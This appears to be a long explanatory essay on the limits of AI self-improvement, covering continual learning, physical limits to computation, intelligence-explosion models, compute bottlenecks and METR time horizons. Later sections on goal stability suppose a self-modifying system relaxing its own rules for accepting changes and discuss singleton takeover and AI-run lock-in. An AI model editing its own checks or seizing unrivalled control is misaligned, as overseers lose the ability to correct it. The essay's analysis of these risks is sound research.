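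Writing new knowledge into the weights brings back forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reduced it by having a model act as its own teacher. The teacher sees a worked example along with the question, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's at each word. This works partly because the right example in the prompt helps the model so much, raising its score on a test of using software tools from 42% to 100%. The teacher also stays close to how the model already behaves, so the student doesn't have to change much. One model learned three skills in turn this way and kept all three, whereas a model given ordinary training on the same examples lost each skill as it moved on to the next.

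Three skills are few for a system that goes on learning, and keeping old knowledge is only sometimes right. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study led from UC Berkeley, compared eight methods on several kinds of change, mostly using one model with 8 billion parameters. A variant of self-distillation, which used the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher, did best at accumulating unrelated skills. It did badly at updating facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Its score on facts that had *not* changed fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

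Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, handled the changed facts better without altering the others. But it did poorly at predicting share prices from company reports, where a right answer is often due to luck. A method that rewrote the model's instructions learned finance questions quickly but lost almost all of the gain once it moved on to biology. No method did best on every task, so a system on its own would have to recognise what kind of change it faced before choosing how to learn from it.

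*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of the trade-off between keeping old facts and learning new ones. Developers often shrink a finished model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. Many slightly different weights round to the same value, and the team used this slack to store new facts without changing the rounded file. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model six sets of facts in sequence, rehearsing samples of the earlier sets as they went. At the end, the model retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But its score on each newly taught set fell by about half over the sequence, from 0.761 for the first to 0.376 for the last. In a second run, it fell from 0.818 to 0.447.

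In another of their sequences, after five later sets, rehearsal raised retention of the first set from 19.3% to 84.8%. But even with rehearsal, a model trained on 3,000 facts in sequence could recall only 31.0% of them, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on them all at once.

Part of this comes from confining new knowledge to the slack, which fills up. Liu and colleagues estimate that a smaller model's slack can hold two to three and a half times as much as the first set puts there. They can renew the slack by rounding the weights again, but this requires a new file and slightly reduces the model's general ability. A system free to change all its weights wouldn't have this particular limit.

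*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) goes further and trains a model to choose how to write what it reads into its weights. Each update changes the model that will make the next one, so a flaw in how it updates could compound. None of the experiments described here that changed a large model's weights went beyond six stages. Such short runs can show forgetting, but they are far too short to rule out the slow decline that Dohare and colleagues needed hundreds of tasks to detect. Evidence like this therefore cannot yet establish how long a frontier model could keep learning while in use.

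### Worlds that run out of lessons

Learning can also stop because there is nothing left in the world to learn. AdA, the DeepMind agent whose progress levelled off after about a month, had a seemingly inexhaustible supply of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes its training in simulated rooms full of coloured objects. Each task had a goal and some rules, which were often hidden, so AdA had to discover them by trial and error. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. On tasks it had never seen, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players did. The team combined 50,000 room layouts with 500,000 games to get 25 billion tasks, and an automatic curriculum kept picking ones that were neither too easy nor too hard.

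The 25 billion tasks ran out of novelty in a month, probably because they were combinations of the same few ingredients. Similarly, a good bridge player stops meeting new ideas long before she has seen all 635 billion possible hands. Hughes and colleagues attribute the loss of novelty to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of AdA's network. They think that with ten times the computing power, AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended.

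The team's comparisons support both explanations. Agents trained on the full 25 billion tasks did better on unfamiliar ones than agents trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger agent. Increasing the agent from 6 million to 265 million parameters also helped, especially on the tasks where agents did worst. But when the rooms were too simple, for instance with flat floors, increasing the agent's size helped less. So the agent and its world have to grow together, and enlarging either one delays the plateau but does not remove it.

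POET, an earlier system, trains a population of simulated walkers, each paired with its own obstacle course, and adds new courses by mutating existing ones. Walkers sometimes move to another's course, and some end up crossing courses they could not have learned to cross through direct training on those courses alone. In the original version, a short list of numbers describes each course, such as the width of its gaps and the height of its stumps, so walkers cannot learn to climb ladders if no number describes them. Hughes and colleagues point out that POET must level off once the walkers can cross every course the list can describe.

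The obvious next step is to have a model invent the tasks. Hughes and colleagues give Voyager as an early example, in which a language model sets itself goals in the game Minecraft and saves successful programs in a library for later use. They also point to models such as Genie, which generate interactive worlds. This removes the designer's fixed list but may not remove the limit, since Minecraft is one game and a world generator is trained on a particular collection of data.

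Another approach has one copy of a model write problems and another solve them, sometimes starting with no outside data. Chen and colleagues list shrinking variety as a typical failure of self-improving loops, and conclude that open-ended improvement is still bounded in every respect anyone has been able to measure. A system connected to the real world would at least not be limited to a designer's fixed list of problems.

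### A world too big to finish

The real world raises the opposite difficulty. Khurram Javed, then a PhD student at the University of Alberta, set out the "big world hypothesis" in a seminar summarised by Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute. He argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't store the best way of behaving in every situation. He later developed the idea with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and one of the Alberta researchers behind continual backpropagation.

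A driver who can remember the streets of only one town at a time has to learn each town when she arrives and forget the last one. She never finishes learning, even if nobody builds a new road, because what she needs to know changes as she moves. Forgetting is part of doing her job well. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) say in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that an agent with this kind of limit must take in, keep and discard the right information.

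People sometimes hear this as a promise of endless progress, and it isn't one. The driver is no better at getting around her hundredth town than her second. Or take an agent that learns 100 facts a day, in a world where 1% of what it knows goes out of date each day. If it knows K facts today, tomorrow it will know

0.99 K + 100.

Suppose a system learns 100 facts a day and loses 1% of what it knows each day. Starting from nothing, it knows about 9,700 facts after a year. However long it keeps learning, it never gets past 10,000, because at that point it would lose facts as fast as it gains them. To know more, it has to learn faster or pick facts that last longer, and it needs enough memory to hold them.

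*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. It treats the agent as part of the world it lives in, such as Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells whose simple rules are enough to build a working computer. Because the grid is endless, an agent made of cells is always smaller than its world. The paper defines an agent's interactivity as high when its future behaviour is complex but the agent can predict it from past experience. This resembles the pairing of novelty and learnability in the definition of open-endedness.

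They show that an agent that stops learning falls short of the best interactivity it could have had. They also prove that its capacity limits its interactivity, since it must divide that capacity between behaving in more complex ways and predicting its own behaviour. So under this theory the agent should never stop learning, but what it can gain from learning is limited. The first result follows partly from the definition of interactivity, which measures continual adaptation, so an agent that doesn't adapt is bound to score badly. Endless adaptation probably also helps with goals such as curing diseases or supplying electricity, but only because germs evolve and equipment ages.

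In the tests, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting. Deep linear networks kept adapting and did better as they grew, but a linear network of any depth can only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

### Starting again with a successor

When an AI's network becomes worse at learning, the AI, unlike a student, can train a new one, or add hardware and train a bigger one. Developers with a lot of new data usually do this already, discarding the old network and training another on the old and new data together. The AI could also return to a copy saved before the decline, which would still learn well but would lack whatever the system had learned since.

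I find this reply convincing as far as plasticity goes. It replaces the question of whether one network can learn forever with the question of what passes from each network to the next.

Each generation has to pass its training data to its successor, or the successor will know only recent things. The computation this requires grows quickly. Suppose each generation adds one batch of data and each successor trains on everything so far. The first ten generations process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches, and the first hundred process 5,050. A system that could keep learning without starting over would have processed 100. There may or may not be enough hardware for repeated retraining, but the system has a strong incentive to find a method that needs less computation.

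One method that takes less compute is to have the old network teach the new one. The Adaptive Agents Team did this with AdA, training one network for 25 billion steps and then having a fresh network of the same size imitate it before learning for itself. The student overtook the teacher, even when the team counted the teacher's experience as part of the student's total. The team thinks this works because the student picks up the teacher's behaviour without the bad internal habits the teacher formed early on. The result is encouraging for the idea that a line of AIs could outlive its individual members. But a student sees only what its teacher does while teaching, so a skill the teacher never has occasion to use can vanish between generations, as rare words do when a model trains on its predecessor's text.

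A model can use notes written by a quite different model, and how much the notes help can depend on which model wrote them. In *Learning on the Job*, Mistral Large solved 51 of the 97 tasks at least once when it read notes written by Anthropic's Sonnet, compared with 32 when it used its own.

Know-how is harder to hand over than findings. Chen and colleagues describe automated research systems whose results improve from one project to the next, but which build up no knowledge of how to do research, a problem one paper calls "scientific amnesia." A successor trained by such a system might inherit all of its findings and still repeat its mistakes.

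The old network also needs a way to check that the new one is at least as good, including at things that come up once in a century. It must also check that the new one still has the same goals, which is harder. Somebody has to keep the archive, decide what goes into it, and test each successor before it takes over, but that need not be a human. An AI could make the last step safer than people could by keeping the old network on a disk and restarting it whenever the new one turned out to have forgotten something.

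## What computation and physics allow

If each AI in a series trains its successor on everything it and its predecessors have learned, every generation needs more computation than the last. Computation takes matter and energy, and Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that the physical limits on what matter and energy can do will apply to all future hardware. He did not work out how far away those limits are, which determines how much they matter.

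### What a kilogram could compute

When a computer erases a bit, it resets a memory cell that could have held either a 0 or a 1. It can't do this without giving off heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that the heat is at least

k_B T ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One watt therefore pays for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second.

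Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws about 700 watts and does about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules. An operation takes roughly a thousand elementary logic steps. If every step erases a bit, the chip uses roughly 240,000 times the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit, and newer chips are only a few times better. Closing the H100's gap would take about 18 doublings of efficiency. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, conventional chips would reach the limit in about 45 years.

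There are two ways to reduce or avoid the energy a computer needs to erase information. A colder computer needs less energy for each erasure, although cooling it also takes energy unless its surroundings are cold. A computer whose every step can run backwards never has to erase anything, so it can avoid the energy needed for erasure entirely, but so far engineers have built only small prototypes.

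Other limits apply even to a reversible computer. In the table, h is Planck's constant, ħ is h/2π, c is the speed of light, and E is the total energy. For one kilogram, E is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules.

| Limit | Formula | For one kilogram | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margolus–Levitin bound | 4E/h | 5.4 × 10^50 a second | How often a system can change from one distinguishable state to another |
| Bremermann's limit | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second | How fast a mass m can process information |
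| Bekenstein bound | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 bits in a one-litre sphere | How much information fits inside a sphere of radius R |

The first two express nearly the same idea. Bremermann's figure is the older one and is exactly a quarter of the other.

In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that used all the energy in its mass to compute. It would do about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, roughly 10^32 times as many logic steps as an H100. It would store about 10^31 bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's bound allows. Its temperature would be more than half a billion degrees, and if it radiated freely it would give off about as much power as the Sun. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, so Lloyd's figure for its speed is only an upper limit.

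### A finite memory must repeat itself

A machine with N bits of memory has 2^N possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no input, each state determines the next, so once it returns to an earlier state it repeats the same loop forever. It must return within 2^N steps, because by then no new states remain. A three-bit machine, for example, has eight states and must repeat one by its eighth step. Most machines repeat much sooner. If each state's successor is chosen at random and then fixed, the first repeat typically comes after about 2^(N/2) steps.

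So no closed, deterministic machine of fixed size can produce new things forever. This can be proved without any physics, but it hardly matters in practice, because the hardware would wear out long before the machine had to repeat itself. Just 300 bits have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the number of possible states of that memory has about 190 billion digits.

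A learning machine would fill its memory long before it ran out of new states. A machine with N bits can't store more than N bits of knowledge at any moment, however many states it passes through. For example, a counter that adds one at every step passes through all 2^N of its states without learning anything.

A machine can avoid the limit in the proof by taking outside input or by adding memory. With outside input, a machine of fixed size can keep doing new things, because the same internal state can lead to different next states. But it still has only N bits, so it must keep discarding old information to store more. To accumulate knowledge without limit, it has to add memory without limit, which takes matter and energy.

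### How far a system could expand

A system that starts with a one-gigawatt data centre and doubles its power supply every year would need the whole output of the Sun after 58 years.

It could then spread to other stars, but it couldn't keep doubling at that rate. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of spreading at nearly the speed of light, it would need another 260 years to double that volume, and after a million years it would need another 260,000. Exponential growth in hardware therefore has to end, on this schedule within a century.

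Even the slower growth would stop. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and about 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are already receding too fast for a signal sent now ever to reach them. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that any observer can process at most about 10^120 bits in the entire future. That is about 400 doublings, so a civilisation whose computing power kept doubling every 18 months would reach the limit in about 600 years. Physicists also usually assume that the region any observer can reach has a finite number of possible states, equivalent to about 10^122 bits. If they are right, the argument about repetition applies even to the largest possible computer.

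These cosmological limits are less certain than the others. Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a mind in an ever-cooling universe could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy, by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating in between. His plan would not work in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, because such a universe never cools below about 10^−30 K, so the energy needed to erase a bit never falls to zero. But that temperature limit assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant, and some surveys since 2024 have found hints that it is weakening.

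The computer scientist Toby Walsh listed physical limits among six objections to runaway AI in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, took up the six in turn. He agreed that the limits exist, but answered that they may be so far off that they would make no difference to anyone watching. (He added that physical constants might change over time, which is much weaker.)

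His main answer holds even without Lloyd's fireball, using only Landauer's limit. A data centre with a million H100s would need about a gigawatt and do about 10^21 operations a second. Estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain centre on roughly 10^15 operations a second, though they could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. On that estimate, the data centre has the raw computing power of a million brains. Chips at Landauer's limit, using the same electricity, would have the power of 350 billion brains, more than forty times the number of people alive. Raw computing power isn't intelligence, but physics clearly doesn't limit machines to anything near the human level.

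So Walsh is right that "unbounded" is false if taken literally, and Yampolskiy is right that anyone worried about superintelligence should take very little comfort from that.

### When diminishing returns still add up

Walsh also objected that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times and still never get past some fixed level, as happens when each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. Yampolskiy replied that gains can shrink and still add up to infinity. His example is the harmonic series,

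1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which eventually passes any number one cares to name.

The mathematics is correct, but the series grows extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10^43 to pass 100. The series also leaves out how much computation each improvement takes. Suppose the nth improvement adds 1/n to a system's capability. The table compares the total gain from two amounts of computation if the nth improvement takes one operation, n² operations, or 2^n operations. The smaller amount, 10^30 operations, is about what the million chips would do in 30 years. The larger is roughly all the computation the universe allows.

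| Cost of nth improvement | Steps for 10^30 operations | Total gain | Steps for 10^120 operations | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^30 | 69.7 | 10^120 | 276.9 |
| n² | 1.4 × 10^10 | 24.0 | 1.4 × 10^40 | 93.0 |
| 2^n | 98 | 5.2 | 397 | 6.6 |

In the last row, the first n improvements take 2^(n+1) − 2 operations in total. The 397th brings the total to about 6.5 × 10^119, and the system doesn't have enough operations left for the 398th. Going from one data centre to the resources of the reachable universe raises the total gain from 5.2 to 6.6. The nth improvement adds the same gain in every row, so the totals differ only because the improvements require different numbers of operations.

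A gain of 6.6 would be enormous if one unit were the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. The gains also might not shrink. If every improvement added a full unit but still needed twice as much computation as the last, the universe could support a total gain of 397. Yampolskiy suggests that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as the system gets better at making them, which is possible, but he offers no evidence for it. An improvement might also reduce the computation needed for the next one. The harmonic series shows only that diminishing returns don't *have* to lead to a ceiling. To find out whether they do, somebody would have to measure how much computation each successive improvement needs.

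### Recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this difficulty a name in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a system's resistance to improvement its recalcitrance, and writes

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system. As an AI improves, it can put more effort into improving itself, so the top of the fraction rises. What happens next depends on the bottom.

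Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, compared constant recalcitrance with recalcitrance that rises as a system improves. To illustrate, suppose a system's intelligence, I, starts at 1 and its optimisation power also equals I. If recalcitrance stays at 10, intelligence grows at a rate of I/10 a year, doubling about every seven years and reaching about 1,100 after 70 years. If recalcitrance is instead 10 × I, because each discovery is harder to find than the last, intelligence grows by 0.1 a year and reaches only 8 after 70 years.

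The second system's intelligence grows without limit, though not explosively. How alarming that is also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Benthall notes that Bostrom proposed no unit. If each extra point meant a tenfold increase in what the system could do, even slow, steady growth in points would be dramatic.

Benthall then asked what recalcitrance would be for one particular skill, prediction. He treated a predictor as something that starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and revises those probabilities as data arrive. It could improve in four ways:

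- It could calculate the revisions more accurately, until they were perfect.
- It could calculate them faster, until it reached the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior. But a prior is by definition whatever the system believed before it saw the data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one by itself.
- It could get better data, which means interacting with whatever it wants to predict.

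So thought alone can improve accuracy and speed, but only up to a point. After that, the system needs new hardware or new data, and getting either depends on its surroundings as well as its intelligence. The information bounds led to much the same conclusion about data, and this argument extends it to hardware.

This is a convincing account of where self-improvement by thought alone must end, but Benthall went further and concluded that concern about an intelligence explosion was misplaced. That doesn't follow, because he showed that there are limits without showing that any system is near them. Perfect revision of probabilities takes an impossible amount of computation in all but the simplest problems, so every real predictor relies on approximations, and nobody knows how much better those could get. A superintelligence could also improve its data and hardware if it can order experiments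 and design chips. Yampolskiy pointed out in his 2015 paper that a system gets better at improving itself if it invents a faster kind of memory, but only gets bigger if it buys more of a kind it already has.

### Ruling out a runaway

Some writers use "singularity" for something stronger than fast growth, namely capability that would become infinite at a definite date. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, worked out when that can happen. Suppose capability I grows at the rate

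dI/dt = a × I^p.

If p = 1, growth is exponential. With a = 0.1 per year, capability I doubles about every seven years and always stays finite. If p > 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Starting from I = 1, this period is 1/(a(p − 1)) years, so with p = 2 and the same a, capability would become infinite after ten years.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before capability reaches infinity. Jafari and colleagues show how to calculate a cap on a facility's processing rate from its physical constraints. By Landauer's principle, its power supply, cooling and operating temperature limit how many bits it can erase per second. Its memory and network connections limit how many bits it can move. The lowest of these limits is the cap. They prove that capability can't become infinite in a finite time if the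 processing rate stays within a fixed limit and the capability gained from each bit grows at most in proportion to the system's existing capability.

The proof needs both conditions. A limit on power isn't enough, because a system could in theory become so much more efficient that its growth ran away on a constant supply. The paper proposes ways to estimate p from records of computing power and benchmark scores, so that a laboratory could check which side of the threshold it was on. But a value of p fitted to past progress may not hold for a system that changes how it does research.

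The result also still allows exponential growth, which at the example's rate would multiply capability by about 22,000 in a century. The scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend measures how close a system's errors have come to the lowest level possible. If the estimate of that level is correct, the scale has a maximum, so capability measured on it couldn't become infinite whatever the value of p. A few quick doublings past human ability would be enough to raise the concerns people have about runaway AI, even if capability stayed finite.

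### Can more thinking replace more chips?

In the near term, the physics of computation matters less than how many chips a laboratory has. Even if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, and a company could run millions of them, they would still need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of tests.

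Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a firm can largely replace one input with another. When it is below 1, each input is of little use without the other, like cooks and ovens. Suppose that research needs labour and computing power in equal shares, and that computing power stays fixed while labour grows:

| Labour | Research output if σ = 0.5 | Research output if σ = 2 |
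|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.000 | 250,500 |

With σ at 0.5, no number of researchers can do more than double the output.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing power and employees from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the firms responded by using much more of it per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

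But models also grew enormously, so testing an idea at nearly full scale required a bigger experiment every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value has no meaning in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

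The two estimates give opposite answers, and the data are too limited to show which is right, so σ arguably hasn't been measured yet. There are only 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. The split between research and training comes from a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research computing for every three on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every firm in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be "badly wrong" if it did.

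Even the low estimate wouldn't stop progress. In the model, if σ is below 1, growth keeps accelerating only if each improvement in algorithms makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because then human researchers alone could have caused an explosion. If improvements get harder to find, progress continues more slowly. Under one reasonable setting of the model, the quality of algorithms eventually grows with the square of time. These results assume a fixed supply of chips, so they wouldn't apply to a system that could build its own.

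Later work has refined the question without answering it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the chips used to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train the next model, because a shortage of any one, or of people, could hold up the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that gets more AI research out of each chip from progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. It states that its model doesn't cover the conditions under which a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion.

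*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence from inside a company. It reports on an 11-week investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

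A bottleneck could explain why a twelvefold increase in productivity came with only about twice the progress. In the example with σ at 0.5, multiplying labour by 12 multiplies output by 1.85, close to the 1.9 estimated for progress. The match is partly luck, since the 12 comes from informal polls of people using the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a year in which most of them had weaker models. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that view.

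However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey in which the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep its coding agents for three months. This is weak evidence that computing power was not the only thing limiting the team.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of current progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a given model completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original results showed the horizon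 doubling every four months, and the update finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. A working year of about 2,000 hours is about 11 doublings from one hour, so at the original rate the horizon would reach it in late 2028.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR had misjudged how long people take by about as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the measured horizon were ten hours, the true one could be anything from about four to 23 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks,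 which might also change the doubling time.

It is more doubtful whether the trend carries over to real research. Ramez Naam doesn't think it does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that test tasks are tidier than real work and that the gap between forecasts and actual use is growing. OpenAI's own figures partly support him. In October 2026 its agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their horizon on this work was therefore a few hours at most, whereas doubling every four months from one hour in March 2025 would have given 16 hours by July 2026. Both success rates had at least doubled since March 2026, though. The agents' success rate also varied widely between kinds of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

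The gap is wider on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This fits the earlier pattern of AI improving fastest where its answers can be checked.

The time horizon is good evidence that current AI is improving quickly and that shortages of chips or labour haven't stopped it yet. It is very weak evidence of where improvement ends, because growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for years, and 20 months of data isn't enough to tell it from growth that won't. The measure also depends on how long a person takes to finish a task, so it can't cover tasks that no person could finish, which are mainly where a superintelligence would differ from people.

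## Whether goals and unity survive constant change

A system that keeps improving for years will change itself many times, and any of those changes could alter its goals as well as its abilities. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering the goals unnoticed, the goals have a 90% chance of surviving 100 changes, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

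If each change to a superintelligence carries an independent risk of losing its goals, the goals have some chance of surviving endless change only if the risks shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. For example, if the first change carries a risk of 1% and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%. If every change carries the same risk, however small, the goals will eventually be lost.

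It is harder to keep the risk falling when a system can rewrite more of itself. If a program can edit its rules for accepting changes, and not only its notes, it might relax those rules, and every later change would then face a weaker test. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that guarantees for one version of the rules need checking again after each revision.

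A capable system would have a reason to be careful about changing itself. Suppose its goal is to cure malaria, and it considers an edit that would make it collect stamps instead. It would judge the edit by its current goal, foresee fewer cures, and reject it. The survey cites formal results on goal preservation, but they are conditional and concern idealised agents. The malaria argument also covers only effects that the system foresees. The system could still accept an edit that made it faster but accidentally made it slightly less concerned with malaria.

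### Storing a goal for a million years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a detailed case for stability in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. They call a feature of the future "locked in" when its range of plausible outcomes shrinks sharply. They argue that such AI would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years, with AIs doing all the essential work.

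The argument starts from the claim that a computer could store an entire mind and run it whenever a hard case came up. Writing preserves only an author's words, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology.

Digital copies can also be extremely reliable. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, and each has a 0.001 chance of going wrong in a given year. Once a year, it compares them and replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two. This fails only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of

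3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. Over a million years that still adds up to about three expected failures, so three copies are too few. Adding copies helps very quickly:

| Copies | Chance of failure in a year | Chance of failure in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically certain |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.0035% |

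These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. If 1% of each copy's errors come from a cause that affects all the copies, the failure rate with three copies rises from 3 to about 13 in a million a year, and adding more copies can't bring it below 10 in a million. Forethought accepts that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger accidents such as a meteor strike, and recommends spreading the copies across the Earth and eventually across space.

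An AI that works in the world has to learn, and learning could change its values even without hardware errors. The proposed remedy is to keep reference copies that have learned nothing since the institution began. The institution would reset ordinary workers to a tested state as often as their jobs allowed. For hard decisions, it would wake several reference copies, describe the situation to each in a different way, and let them compare their conclusions.

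Forethought considers the arguments about storage and holding off outside threats solid. It is less sure that anyone can give AIs the intended goals and rule out every source of drift. The institution would also need unrivalled military and economic power to begin with. Given all that, Forethought thinks it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. The limits would then be the supply of usable energy and any physical event that disrupted the whole universe.

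This is an argument for AI institutions, with supervisors, tests and procedures for settling disagreements. It gives little support to the idea that a single mind could do without such institutions.

The most cautious institution would also be a poor learner. If some argument kept changing the AIs' values, the institution could forbid them to think about it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change. Forethought is especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because that would be compatible with complete stagnation. Stability of this kind therefore doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence could both keep its goals and go on learning without limit.

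### What a perfect copy leaves open

Suppose an institution stores the instruction "preserve democracy, with one vote for each person" without error, and a few centuries later people can copy their minds. If a woman makes a thousand copies of herself before an election, do she and her copies get one vote or a thousand and one? The instruction doesn't settle this because it was written before anyone could copy a mind, so two honest officials could read the same text and govern in opposite ways.

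A stored mind can preserve a goal better than a stored sentence can, because somebody can ask it how the goal applies to a new case. But to judge a case about copying, a mind from before copying was invented would first have to learn what copying is, how people use it and what they think of it. It has to learn enough to understand the case, but if it learns a great deal, it may no longer judge as its original would have.

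Forethought suggests looking for signs that a judge's values have drifted. The judge's verdict might plainly contradict the original instruction. A less informed copy of the judge might hear a fair summary of the judge's reasoning and object that the judge had broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the verdict might depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

These tests would catch some drift, but they can't always distinguish it from learning. A less informed copy may object because it hasn't yet understood something. Many people would want their values to improve as they learned more, and Forethought allows for institutions that accept change from sources they endorse, such as moral reflection or a vote. Such an institution has to decide which changes count as improvements, and it might not be able to do so from a perfect copy of its original goal.

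### The case against a singleton

A singleton, a term Nick Bostrom proposed in 2005, is a single decision-making agency with no rival at the highest level. It could be a world government or one AI that controlled everything. *God Hates Singletons*, Wolf Tivy's 2023 essay in Palladium, argues that no singleton could last, because neither a mind nor a state can stay fully unified or keep its values fixed.

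One of Tivy's reasons is that concepts go out of date. His example is liberty, which Americans understood fairly clearly in the 18th century but which has since become ambiguous, partly through its own success. He argues that any set of values is a simplified model of the world, and that a successful agent changes the world until the model no longer fits. A superintelligence would do this faster than people have.

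This is a good argument about goals like liberty, but some goals should keep their meaning for longer. "Keep a tonne of gold in this vault" will mean much the same in a million years, because gold is an element and a tonne is a fixed quantity. But hardly anyone would want a superintelligence with a goal like that, and the goals people care about are mostly vaguer.

Tivy also expects the parts of a singleton to turn against each other. Armies, spy agencies and industries develop their own politics, and he thinks AI departments would too, even if they agreed on ultimate values. A singleton has no outside enemy to force its departments to cooperate. A ruler who tried to impose order would either lose track of the departments or absorb so many of their conflicts that his own mind became incoherent.

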